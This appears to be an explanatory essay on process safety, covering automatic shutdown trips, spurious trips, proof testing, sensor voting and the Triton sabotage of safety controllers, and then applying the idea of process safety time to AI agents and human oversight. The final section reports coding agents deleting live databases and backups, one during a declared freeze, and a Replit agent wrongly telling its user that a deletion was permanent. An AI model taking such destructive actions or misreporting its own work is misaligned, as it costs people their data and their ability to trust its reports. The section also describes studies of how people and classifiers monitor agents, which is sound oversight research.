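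One false reading can also shut down much more than the equipment it concerns. In another of their scenarios, a false high-level reading closes the inlet of a vessel that supplies gas to the compressors, so the compressors stop. Pressure builds in the separator upstream until a trip closes its inlet too. The next separator back then fills with liquid and also trips. The later trips all respond to real upsets, but the facility loses its entire production because one transmitter was wrong.

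### The danger of starting again

A restart takes the plant through unusual conditions and requires steps operators seldom perform. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) calls startup "a particularly vulnerable time". A CSB safety digest cites industry guidance that incidents are five times more frequent during startup than in normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study in which half of refinery incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent operations. The fivefold figure comes from a 1995 book that drew on older loss records, and both figures include planned startups, so neither gives the risk of restarting after a spurious trip.

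Even a small risk per restart can matter. Suppose each restart of Goteti's vessel carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident. One spurious trip a year would then cause such an accident once in 10,000 years on average, ten times as often as the company allows. The vessel would still be safer than without the automatic trip, when it would rupture once in 1,000 years, but most of the remaining risk would come from restarts after spurious trips.

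A stopped unit is not always safe, either. In 2002 a distillation column at First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi exploded and injured three workers, five weeks after operators had shut it down. The column still held about 4,500 litres of mononitrotoluene, a raw material for dyes. CSB found that steam leaking through valves had heated the chemical until it decomposed.

The Petro Solutions warns that frequent spurious trips can also lead operators to bypass a trip they no longer trust. Emerson similarly describes operators who let fuel tanks overflow because, after earlier instrument faults, they didn't believe a working alarm. A very sensitive trip can therefore provide less protection than a slower one that operators leave switched on.

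### A refinery trip that waits five minutes

Gould designed the trip on the refinery's steam pipework to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. Two supplies of spray water, one at high pressure and one at medium pressure, normally cool the steam to 230°C. If only the high-pressure supply fails, the medium-pressure supply can bring the steam back to 230°C, provided the control system has time to increase its flow.

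Recovering from an unnecessary shutdown could take several shifts, because the pipes and valves must cool and warm up slowly to avoid thermal shock. The loss of steam could also set off safety shutdowns elsewhere in the refinery.

Gould's solution uses two set points:

- **At 280°C, a five-minute timer starts.** If the steam cools below 280°C before the timer ends, nothing shuts down. Otherwise the trip closes the steam valve.
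- **At 400°C, the trip closes the valve immediately.**

The older pipework downstream also has a limit of 280°C, but its wall heats up more slowly than the steam, so the steam can be above 280°C for several minutes before the wall is. Gould's simulations, published in PTQ, gave these times, counted from the failure:

| Event | Only high-pressure water fails | Both supplies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Steam reaches 280°C and the timer starts | 44 s | 6 s |
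| Steam reaches 400°C | Never (it levels off at 393°C) | 3 min 47 s |
| Trip begins to act | 5 min 44 s | 3 min 47 s |
| Pipe wall reaches 280°C | 6 min 56 s | 5 min 6 s |

The process safety time in each case is therefore:

slower failure: 44 s + 5 min delay + 1 min 12 s for the trip = 6 min 56 s

faster failure: 3 min 47 s + 1 min 19 s for the trip = 5 min 6 s

The timer alone would not protect the pipe in the faster failure. It would start at 6 seconds and end at 5 minutes 6 seconds, just as the pipe wall reached its limit, and the valve would still have to close. The higher set point starts the trip 79 seconds earlier.

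The delay does not weaken the protection, because it uses only time the trip does not need. The 6 minutes 56 seconds is calculated without any help from the control system, so even if the control system does nothing, the trip still has 72 seconds to act after the timer ends. If the control system recovers, the plant keeps running. The simulation cannot show whether that recovery will happen within five minutes, but it gives operators a target when they tune the controller.

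The higher set point is only 7 degrees above the steam's highest temperature in the slower failure. If the real steam became slightly hotter than the simulated steam, the trip would act immediately and shut the system down unnecessarily, but the pipe would be safe. Raising the set point would make an unnecessary shutdown less likely but would leave the trip less time to act in the faster failure.

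The trip's response time of 15 to 60 seconds fits within the 72 seconds, but the half rule allows only 36, so the slowest response would break it. A 60-second trip would meet the rule only if the delay were shortened to 4 minutes 12 seconds. Gould expects the five-minute delay to leave enough margin, and would shorten it if detailed calculations showed otherwise. Those calculations should allow for ageing. If a 60-second response slowed by 2 percent a year, the 12-second margin would be gone in about nine years.

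A timer also creates new ways to make mistakes. If a technician entered ten minutes instead of five, the trip would act too late in the slower failure, and a test that timed only the valve would not reveal the error. The designer has to decide what happens if the steam briefly cools below 280°C and then heats up again. If the timer restarted from zero, the trip could wait another five minutes with the pipe wall already hot.

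### Voting among sensors

A delay can prevent an unnecessary shutdown when the control system can correct a real upset. It does not help when a faulty sensor keeps reading high, so plants often compare several sensors instead. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can trigger the trip. In a two-out-of-two arrangement, both must read above the set point, and in a two-out-of-three arrangement, any two must.

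Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 100 real demands and reads falsely high once in ten years. Technicians repair a sensor that reads falsely high within a day, and the sensors fail independently. A two-out-of-three arrangement misses a demand if any two of its sensors miss it:

3 × 0.01² = 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300

For a spurious trip, any of the three sensors has to read falsely high first, and then one of the other two has to do the same within a day:

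(3 × 0.1) × (2 × 0.1 ÷ 365) = 0.00016 per year, or about once in 6,000 years

The same reasoning gives the results for the other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Real demands missed | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 5 years |
| Two out of two | About 1 in 50 | Once in about 18,000 years |
| Two out of three | About 1 in 3,300 | Once in about 6,000 years |

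Adding a second sensor therefore improves one kind of reliability at the expense of the other. If either sensor can trip the plant (one out of two), the plant misses far fewer demands but has twice as many spurious trips. Requiring both sensors to agree (two out of two) almost eliminates spurious trips but doubles the number of missed demands. Two out of three improves both kinds of reliability, because one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

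The very long intervals in the table depend on the sensors failing independently. If 5 percent of each sensor's failures came from a cause that affected all of them, such as a calibration error, a two-out-of-three arrangement would have a spurious trip about once in 190 years and miss about 1 demand in 1,300. A one-out-of-two arrangement would give similar protection, missing about 1 demand in 1,700, but would still have a spurious trip every five years.

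Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas* describes a study that also favoured two-out-of-three transmitters at one of the Malaysian oil company's plants. One-out-of-two transmitters shut the plant down too often, but the plant kept them where they met the safety requirements.

Better voting among sensors cannot prevent spurious trips that start elsewhere in the safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand add the spurious trip rates of the sensors, the logic solver and the final elements. If the trip has two shutdown valves and each closes by mistake once in 50 years, the valves alone cause a spurious trip once in 25 years. Including the sensors, which cause one every 190 years, makes it about once in 22 years, so a fourth sensor would make little difference. Voting also fails when something harmless affects every sensor. For example, reflected sunlight could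 make a whole group of fire detectors signal a fire.

Extra sensors can still be worth buying. Ansari and colleagues estimate that two-out-of-three voting would cost their imaginary facility $8,000, or $800 a year over ten years. If the original transmitter caused one spurious trip in ten years, voting would save at least $938 a year. They recommend any improvement that costs less than twice what it saves. But at one spurious trip in 30 years, the lowest estimate of the saving would fall to $313 a year, and voting would fail this test. They leave out the cost of maintaining the extra sensors.

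### When the stop itself does damage

Closing a valve can be unsafe. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that separates the oil, gas and water from a well. If that valve closes by mistake while the inlet stays open, the closure can create the hazard that the safety system is meant to prevent.

Closing the right valve too quickly can also cause damage, because the pressure surge can burst a pipeline or a ship's hose. The surge travels back along the pipe as a wave, at roughly 1,200 metres per second in water. In a 10-kilometre pipeline, the wave takes about 17 seconds to reach the far end and return. A valve that closes faster than that produces almost the same surge as one that closes instantly. A closing time that is safe on a short pipe can therefore be too short on a long one.

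NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an automatic valve that protected a fuel terminal but overloaded the pipeline supplying it. The Olympic Pipe Line Company had opened the Bayview terminal six months before the accident. The terminal's equipment could withstand only 51 bar, much less than the pressure at which the pipeline could operate. Olympic therefore installed three automatic safeguards at the inlet:

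| Pressure setting | Response |
|---|---|
| 41 bar | A control valve restricts the flow into the terminal |
| 45 bar | A relief valve diverts fuel to a tank |
| 48 bar | A block valve stops the flow completely in about 60 seconds |

On the day of the accident, a controller was switching a petrol delivery from one destination to another, which normally raised the pressure. Controllers usually started a pump to bring it back down, but the control computer stopped responding and he could not start it. The relief valve was also unreliable because it contained parts meant for a much lower pressure. When the block valve closed, the pressure upstream rose from 15 to 103 bar in about a minute.

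The pipe burst at a gouge left by construction work in 1994. About 900 cubic metres of petrol escaped into a creek and caught fire an hour and a half later. Two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

Investigators quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB blames fatal accident on company error* said the surge would probably not have burst a sound pipe. But Olympic had not analysed how the new terminal would affect surges in the pipeline, and the block valve had already closed 41 times, about once every four days. In 13 of those closures, upstream pressure exceeded 69 bar.

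The pressure in the terminal really was too high, so those closures were not spurious trips. Olympic treated the closures as normal because the valve was working as designed. The NTSB named the company's failure to investigate and correct the cause of the closures as one of the causes of the accident.

About 45 minutes after the rupture, the controller reopened the valve and restarted the pumps, apparently unaware that the pipe had burst. Olympic estimated that a third of the petrol escaped during the restart.

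### Slowing or diverting before stopping

A plant can often reduce the surge and the disruption by responding in stages. HSE's guidance for fuel tanks allows an automatic system to close the valve gradually or divert the fuel to another tank.

Slowing the flow also gives the next stage more time. On the 40-metre tank, cutting the flow from 1,000 to 250 cubic metres an hour would lengthen the time between the automatic shutoff level and overflow from about 6 minutes to about 23. The final stop would also cause a smaller surge, because stopping water instantly at half a metre per second raises the pressure by about 6 bar, compared with 24 bar at 2 metres per second. The first stage has to be gradual too, or it will cause a large surge itself.

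Diverting the flow avoids a sudden stop but requires a safe place to send the material. During a failed startup at a BP Amoco plant in Georgia in 2001, an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic was diverted into a tank. CSB found that the plastic gave off gas, foamed into the connecting pipes and solidified, which blocked the vent. Pressure built up, and when workers tried to open the tank about 12 hours later, its cover blew off and killed three of them.

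A staged shutdown can also limit how much of the plant stops. Ansari and colleagues use four levels of shutdown. The mildest stops one piece of equipment, and the second stops one of the facility's two parallel production lines. The third stops the whole plant but keeps the gas and liquid under pressure, and the fourth also releases the pressure. They estimate that the plant takes about three hours to return to normal after the third level and five after the fourth.

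The last stage has to be safe at full flow, because it may have to act when the earlier ones have failed. Bayview's block valve closed while upstream pumps were still pushing fuel towards it. One set of pumps would stop automatically only when its outlet pressure reached about 97 bar. Stopping the pumps before closing the valve would probably have reduced the surge, but the signal would have had to bypass the control computer, which had stopped responding.

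## How automatic trips fail

A spurious trip is obvious as soon as it happens, but a trip can lose its ability to act without any sign. If corrosion seizes a shutdown valve that has stood open for years, the plant runs as before, and nobody finds out until the valve fails to close in a test or an emergency. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* calls a dangerous failure "undetected" if automatic diagnostics do not reveal it. Technicians look for these failures with proof tests, in which they make the trip act and check the result.

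### The chance that an idle trip is broken

Suppose undetected dangerous failures occur at a steady rate λ, and technicians find and repair all of them in a proof test at regular intervals of T. At time t after a test, the chance that the equipment has already failed is about λ × t, as long as this is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λ × T just before the next, so the average is half of that:

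average probability of failure on demand = λ × T ÷ 2

A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, a doctoral thesis, provides a measured rate. One company had 130 valves that protected pipelines from excessive pressure. They had 27 dangerous failures in about 10.4 million hours of combined service, or 0.0226 failures per valve per year. If only proof tests reveal these failures, the results are:

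- **Yearly tests:** 0.0226 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.011, or about 1 in 88
- **Five-yearly tests:** 0.0226 × 5 ÷ 2 = 0.057, or about 1 in 18

Even with yearly tests, this valve's failures alone would leave a trip just short of SIL 2, and sensor and logic solver failures would add to them. The failure rate is based on only 27 failures, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower. The rate may also change as equipment wears. *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes* (2024) warns that a constant failure rate may be unrealistic for valves on the seabed, which degrade in harsh conditions.

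### What proof tests find

Kriescher's full data cover 387 shutdown valves over about 54 million hours. The most common dangerous failure was a valve sticking open or closing only partway, followed by closing too slowly and then by leaking when closed. British regulatory records of riser valves, which isolate an offshore platform from its pipelines, show the same order. They include 109 failures to close between 2006 and 2014.

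Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, collects test results from offshore production facilities every year. Its figures for 2025 average the percentage of failed tests at each facility:

| Equipment | Failed tests in 2025 | Long-run average | Industry limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riser valve, closing | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Riser valve, leakage | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Blowdown valve, which releases gas in an emergency | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
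| Safety valve inside a well | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Gas detector | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Fire detector | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |

The valves failed far more often than the detectors. Each test comes at the end of the interval between tests, when a hidden fault is most likely, so fewer valves would be broken in an emergency at a random time. In tests, 1.3 percent of riser valves failed to close. If faults arise steadily, the chance of a riser valve failing to close in an emergency would be about 0.65 percent.

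Six of the 70 facilities exceeded the failure-rate limit for riser valve closure tests in 2025. That is weak evidence against any one of them, because the average facility ran only 12 of these tests, and one failure in 12 is a rate of 8 percent. The long-run record is stronger evidence, and it shows 30 facilities above the limit.

Proof tests also miss some failures. Kriescher estimates that closing a valve fully and timing it reveals 81 to 87 percent of dangerous failures. The rest are mostly leaks, which most companies do not test for. Technicians may also rely on a position indicator to tell whether the valve has closed, without checking that the part inside has moved.

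Faults that the test cannot find accumulate until the plant overhauls or replaces the valve. If a yearly test finds 85 percent of failures and the plant overhauls the valve after ten years, the average becomes:

(0.85 × 0.0226 × 1 ÷ 2) + (0.15 × 0.0226 × 10 ÷ 2) = 0.027, or about 1 in 38

Nearly two-thirds of this comes from faults the test misses. Testing every six months would improve the result only to about 1 in 46, so adding a leakage test would probably help more.

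A partial-stroke test moves the valve about 20 percent of the way towards closed, so the plant can keep running. In two of Kriescher's three data sets, about 70 percent of failures to close were valves stuck open, which such a test can detect. But the test cannot show that a valve will close completely or in time.

### Why a second valve helps less than expected

If the plant fits a second valve in the same pipe, either one can stop the flow. If the valves fail independently, the average probability that both fail on a demand is (λ × T)² ÷ 3, or about 1 in 5,900. Squaring the average for one valve gives about 1 in 7,800, which is too optimistic because both valves are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before a test.

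Shared causes make a much larger difference. IEC's guidance gives blocked instrument lines, corrosion and erosion as examples. Engineers use β for the share of failures that disable both:

average for two valves ≈ ((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 + β × λ × T ÷ 2

The table applies this to Kriescher's rate, assuming that tests find every fault:

| Failures that disable both valves | Yearly tests | Five-yearly tests |
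|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 230 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 150 |
| 10% | 1 in 790 | 1 in 110 |

At 10 percent, a third identical valve would improve the yearly result only from 1 in 790 to about 1 in 880, if the shared causes disabled all three. Reducing the shared causes would help more. A plant can use valves of different designs, although IEC's guidance notes that identical equipment makes maintenance errors less likely. It can also test them at different times, so that a problem found on one prompts a check of the other.

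The percentages in the table are assumptions. Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) gives a method for calculating the effect of hardware-related common-cause failures. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports that companies must now check for common causes of failure whenever they claim several instrumented safeguards against one event. A combined risk reduction factor above 10,000 needs a quantitative justification.

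### How quickly self-diagnosis must work

Many sensors and logic solvers test themselves, which can reveal a fault in seconds instead of months. Whether the fault must be detected within the process safety time depends on what the safety function does.

For most trips, diagnostic tests only have to run often enough for the trip to meet its required reliability. A fault in the trip on Goteti's vessel, for example, causes no harm unless the pressure also rises before somebody repairs the fault. The same testing requirement applies to redundant equipment, because another channel can still act.

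The test interval plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the process safety time, but only for a function that operates continuously or often, has no redundancy and is the only protection. IEC (1999) set this limit in a final draft of part 2 of IEC 61508, and exida places it in clause 7.4.5.4 of the current second edition. The limit is strict because the failure of a continuous function can itself start the hazardous event. For example, if a burner could explode 60 seconds after its only fuel controller fails, and the fuel valve takes 20 seconds to close, the controller must test itself at intervals of less than 40 seconds.

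IEC lets the designer treat the function as low-demand if the diagnostic tests run more than 100 times as often as demands occur, because a demand is then unlikely to arrive between a fault and the next test. For one demand a day, the tests would have to run more often than every 14.4 minutes. This exception does not apply if a wrong combination of the equipment's own outputs could directly cause the hazardous event.

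IEC (2003) set much the same limit in part 1 of the first edition of IEC 61511. A plant could keep running during repairs to a faulty low-demand trip only if temporary measures reduced the risk by at least as much as the working trip did.

The corresponding clause in the 2016 edition no longer includes a time limit. IEC now requires compensating measures after any dangerous fault is found, and a specified action to reach a safe state if the plant cannot continue safely. If those measures depend on an operator responding to an alarm, the alarm counts as part of the safety instrumented system. Clause 10.3.2 still requires the safety function to act within the process safety time.

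### Bypasses, late tests and changed settings

Technicians often bypass part of a trip to repair or test it while the plant runs. A trip that is out of service for four days a year is unavailable 1.1 percent of the time, which adds as much risk as all the hidden failures of Kriescher's valve when it is tested yearly. A forgotten bypass can easily last longer. Havtil's *Survey of the companies' follow-up of the emergency shutdown (ESD) system* lists forgotten blocking of safety features among the causes of failure that companies reported.

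IEC 61511 requires a safeguard, such as a key lock or password, against unauthorised bypasses, and an alarm or procedure that tells the operator when a bypass is active. The second edition also requires a maximum bypass time and compensating measures while the bypass lasts (Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*). The time limit matters because an alarm alone could stay on the screen for weeks.

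Testing late raises the average probability of failure between tests in proportion to the delay, so doing a yearly test after 18 months raises it by 50%. Havtil found that several facilities did not keep to their own schedules for safety-critical preventive maintenance in 2025. The total backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled in a year, although the safety-critical part fell somewhat.

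A trip can also pass its test with the wrong settings. If someone raised the set point on Goteti's vessel from 3.75 to 4.5 bar to stop nuisance shutdowns, the trip would have two minutes to act instead of five. A test that only commands the valve to close would not reveal the change, so technicians have to apply a rising pressure to the sensor and record the value at which the trip acts. IEC also requires write protection on programmable sensors unless a safety review allows changes.

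A valve that has become too slow can still close, so the test has to record how long closing takes, not only that the valve closed. The test must also leave the equipment ready to work. The switch at Buncefield was not left ready because its padlock was missing.

Some companies in Havtil's survey use unplanned shutdowns as part of their checks. This is sensible if they record which valves closed and how quickly. A successful shutdown alone does not show that every valve worked, because one of a pair may have stopped the flow while the other stayed open.

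### The 2017 attack on a Saudi plant

Sabotage can also disable a trip. E&E News reported that on the evening of 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems shut down part of the Petro Rabigh complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, though engineers in the control room could see nothing wrong with the process.

Intruders had installed malicious software, later named Triton, on the plant's Triconex safety controllers. The FBI says Triton was meant to make safety systems stop working or operate unsafely. According to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*, Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, found that the software exploited a previously unknown flaw to change the controllers' memory and run unauthorised programs.

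The tampering caused a fault in the controllers, so they tripped the plant, taking the process to its safe state. This unneeded shutdown led investigators to the intrusion. If the software had not caused a fault, the plant might have kept operating with a safety system that the intruders controlled. A US indictment later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack, according to SecurityWeek.

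The failure formulas do not cover an attack like this because they apply to faults that arise at random. An intruder can disable every redundant controller with the same software and then cause the upset that the trip should stop. More frequent proof tests would not make such an attack much less likely.

Keeping the safety network separate from other networks is therefore part of the protection. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to clean any laptop that also connects to other networks before connecting it to the safety network. It also said plants should remove and secure the physical key that allows the controller to be programmed, and show operators an alarm whenever the controller is in programming mode.

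The 2016 edition of the IEC standard, published the year before the attack, required a security risk assessment and a design that can withstand the risks it identifies. The ordinary control system may exchange data with the safety system, but its failures and false data must not stop a trip from working. Operators' screens must not allow changes to the safety program. Plants must also normally have a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the final elements without relying on the logic solver, so it could still work if an intruder controlled the logic.

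### How much more dependable than a person?

With good maintenance, even a single-valve trip can be about ten times as dependable as an operator, but poor maintenance can remove most of that advantage. The table uses Kriescher's failure rate and leaves out the sensor and logic solver. Each row adds a problem to the one above:

| Condition | Chance that the trip fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Yearly tests find every fault | 1 in 88 |
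| Tests find only 85% of faults, with an overhaul after ten years | 1 in 38 |
| A bypass is in place for four days a year | 1 in 27 |
| Tests take place every five years instead of yearly | 1 in 13 |

If an operator fails on the usual 1 alarm in 10 and relies on the valve in the first row, the whole response would fail about 1 time in 9. With the valve faults in the last row, it would fail about 1 time in 6, even without the bypass. The trip still fails less often, but only by a factor of about two.

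These comparisons hold only if the operator has enough time and the trip is fast enough, and only for the hazard the trip was built for. A high-pressure trip does not respond to a leaking flange, but an operator may smell the gas and stop the plant. A person with an independent stop button is therefore useful even where the trip is far more reliable.

A trip's logic must also be predictable enough for engineers to test. When a plant uses a general-purpose industrial controller for a SIL 2 function, IEC requires a formal assessment showing, among other things, that the system does not use artificial intelligence or reconfigure itself while running.

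## How fast AI agents can do harm, and how fast people respond

An AI agent can delete a company's database in a few seconds, while a person may need more than a minute just to work out what an agent has been doing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined nearly a million actions that Anthropic's customers' agents took with tools, such as running code or sending messages. Almost half of these actions were software work. Other agents retrieved medical records, sent reminders and placed cryptocurrency trades, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

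For an agent, the process safety time runs from the first wrong action to harm that nobody can undo. Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent of agent actions as irreversible, and its example, an email to a customer, is usually harmless. But a deletion can be undone only if a backup survives, and some agents have deleted the backups too.

### Deletions that took seconds

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin discovered the loss when he returned to the project. No published timeline shows how long the database had been gone.

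Lemkin believed the agent when it told him the deletion was permanent. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, and Replit did recover the data. The agent was therefore unreliable on whether its own mistake could be reversed.

The best-known case with a reported duration happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, says the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent did this with a single instruction to Railway, the company that hosted them. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and says the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment. Computing's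 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

A longer deletion also left little time to react. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's report from September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written a clean-up script that mishandled a type of Windows shortcut, and the script also damaged the project's stored history. The deletion averaged 468 files a second. If the rate was steady, someone who stopped it after 30 seconds would have lost about 14,000 files.

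| Incident | What the agent deleted | Time taken | Was the data recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Not published | Yes |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and backups | 9 s | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 user, July 2026 | Live database | Not published | Partly |
| Claude Code user, September 2026 | 48,218 files | 103 s | Not known |

In the third case, described in the Russian report *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), an agent mistook a live database for a test copy.

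The two times come from the people who lost the data, and the developer in the September case has since deleted the post. No investigator has published system logs to confirm either time. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count does not show how often agents fail, and Cyera sells protection against such failures.

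Stopping an agent partway can also leave the system in an unsafe state. 3DTested describes how a developer named Grigorev used Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys servers and databases. He forgot to supply the file describing what already existed, so the agent began to build duplicates. He noticed and stopped it halfway, then asked it to sort out the duplicates. The clean-up destroyed his live database and its snapshots, including two and a half years of records.

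### Knight Capital, 2012

Two earlier failures of trading software have much better timelines, because regulators investigated them. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the company, Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August 2012, orders meant for the new software activated old, unused code on that server. The old code kept sending orders to the market because it had no working check for when it had bought or sold enough.

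Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders, but its system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Staff spent those minutes looking for the cause. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code there too and increased the losses. The nuclear 30-minute rule is meant to guard against such mistakes.

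The first warnings had come about an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. A monitoring screen showed the positions building up but gave no automatic warning. Nothing stopped the orders when the company's exposure became too large.

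Knight's losses built up gradually, so its process safety time depends on how large a loss counts as the hazardous event. At the average rate, it would have lost its first $10 million in one minute and its first $100 million in ten. An automatic limit on exposure could have stopped the trading before anyone found the faulty server.

### The five-second pause of 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows what a very short automatic stop can do. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large automated sale put downward pressure on the price of E-Mini futures, contracts that track an index of 500 American companies. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

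At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, without anyone having to diagnose the fall first. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, then began to recover shortly afterwards. This sequence does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the explanation is plausible because the pause gave other traders' systems time to place new orders.

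The pause applied only to the futures, just as a trip on one vessel protects only that vessel. Many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

### How long agents run without a person

Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, according to Anthropic. The company later changed how the agent asks for permission, and its *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

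An agent can take many actions in even a short turn. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median tool call took 166 milliseconds. An agent takes fewer than six actions a second because its model also needs time to choose each one, but an action has usually finished by the time a person has read about it.

Many people also supervise several agents at once. At OpenAI, the heaviest users of its coding agent Codex run it for a combined 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock (Vaughan, 2026). Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users find supervising several fast-moving agents mentally exhausting.

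Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The reasons for interrupting give only limited support to that reading. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). These interruptions show that users are paying some attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous action in time. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify the reasons.

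Other research suggests that much supervision happens after the agent has finished its work. Review of finished work was the most visible kind of oversight among the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they did not always read the reasoning an agent displays, because there is too much of it or reading it takes too long.

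### Approving without reading

Permission prompts are meant to let a person stop an agent before it takes a dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with an agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic check, an AI classifier that reviews an agent's actions:

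| Safeguard | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Automatic check | 937 of 1,053 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 of 1,053 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that people stopped only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval as well as the check would have stopped very few extra commands.

The testers missed 86 percent of the dangerous commands, whereas process plants usually assume that a trained operator fails to respond to about 10 percent of alarms. The testers probably did worse because an agent's user may see dozens of harmless prompts a day, while a plant alarm should be rare and should indicate a real problem. The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

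Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the automatic check as part of its product. The testers were also working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had nothing to lose. People protecting their own database might do better, though they would probably still get worse over a session.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections will be about preferences rather than danger, but people seem to look more carefully at requests that are less frequent and more meaningful. This may be why Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

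### How long it takes to understand an agent's work

Someone who does stop to look needs time to understand what they see. *From Watching to Steering*, a 2026 study of a tool that displays an agent's steps visually, timed participants as they answered multiple-choice questions, such as where an error had occurred, about excerpts from ten real coding sessions. They took an average of 99.7 seconds per question with ordinary logs and 44.0 seconds with the visual display.

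Those times start when the person is looking at the right excerpt and has a specific question to answer. They exclude the time needed to notice a problem, find the relevant part of the log and stop the agent. Even so, 99.7 seconds is almost as long as the 103-second deletion in September 2026, and both times are far longer than the nine seconds at PocketOS.

Finding a subtle error takes longer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 tasks the fault was silent, meaning the code passed the automatic checks participants could run. Participants found and fixed 28 of these faults, or 39 percent.

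They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This suggests that careful review of even a single function takes minutes. The longer time includes the repair, so the difference does not prove that five more minutes would have revealed the missed faults.

Participants could not tell when they had failed. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, although better programmers found more faults.

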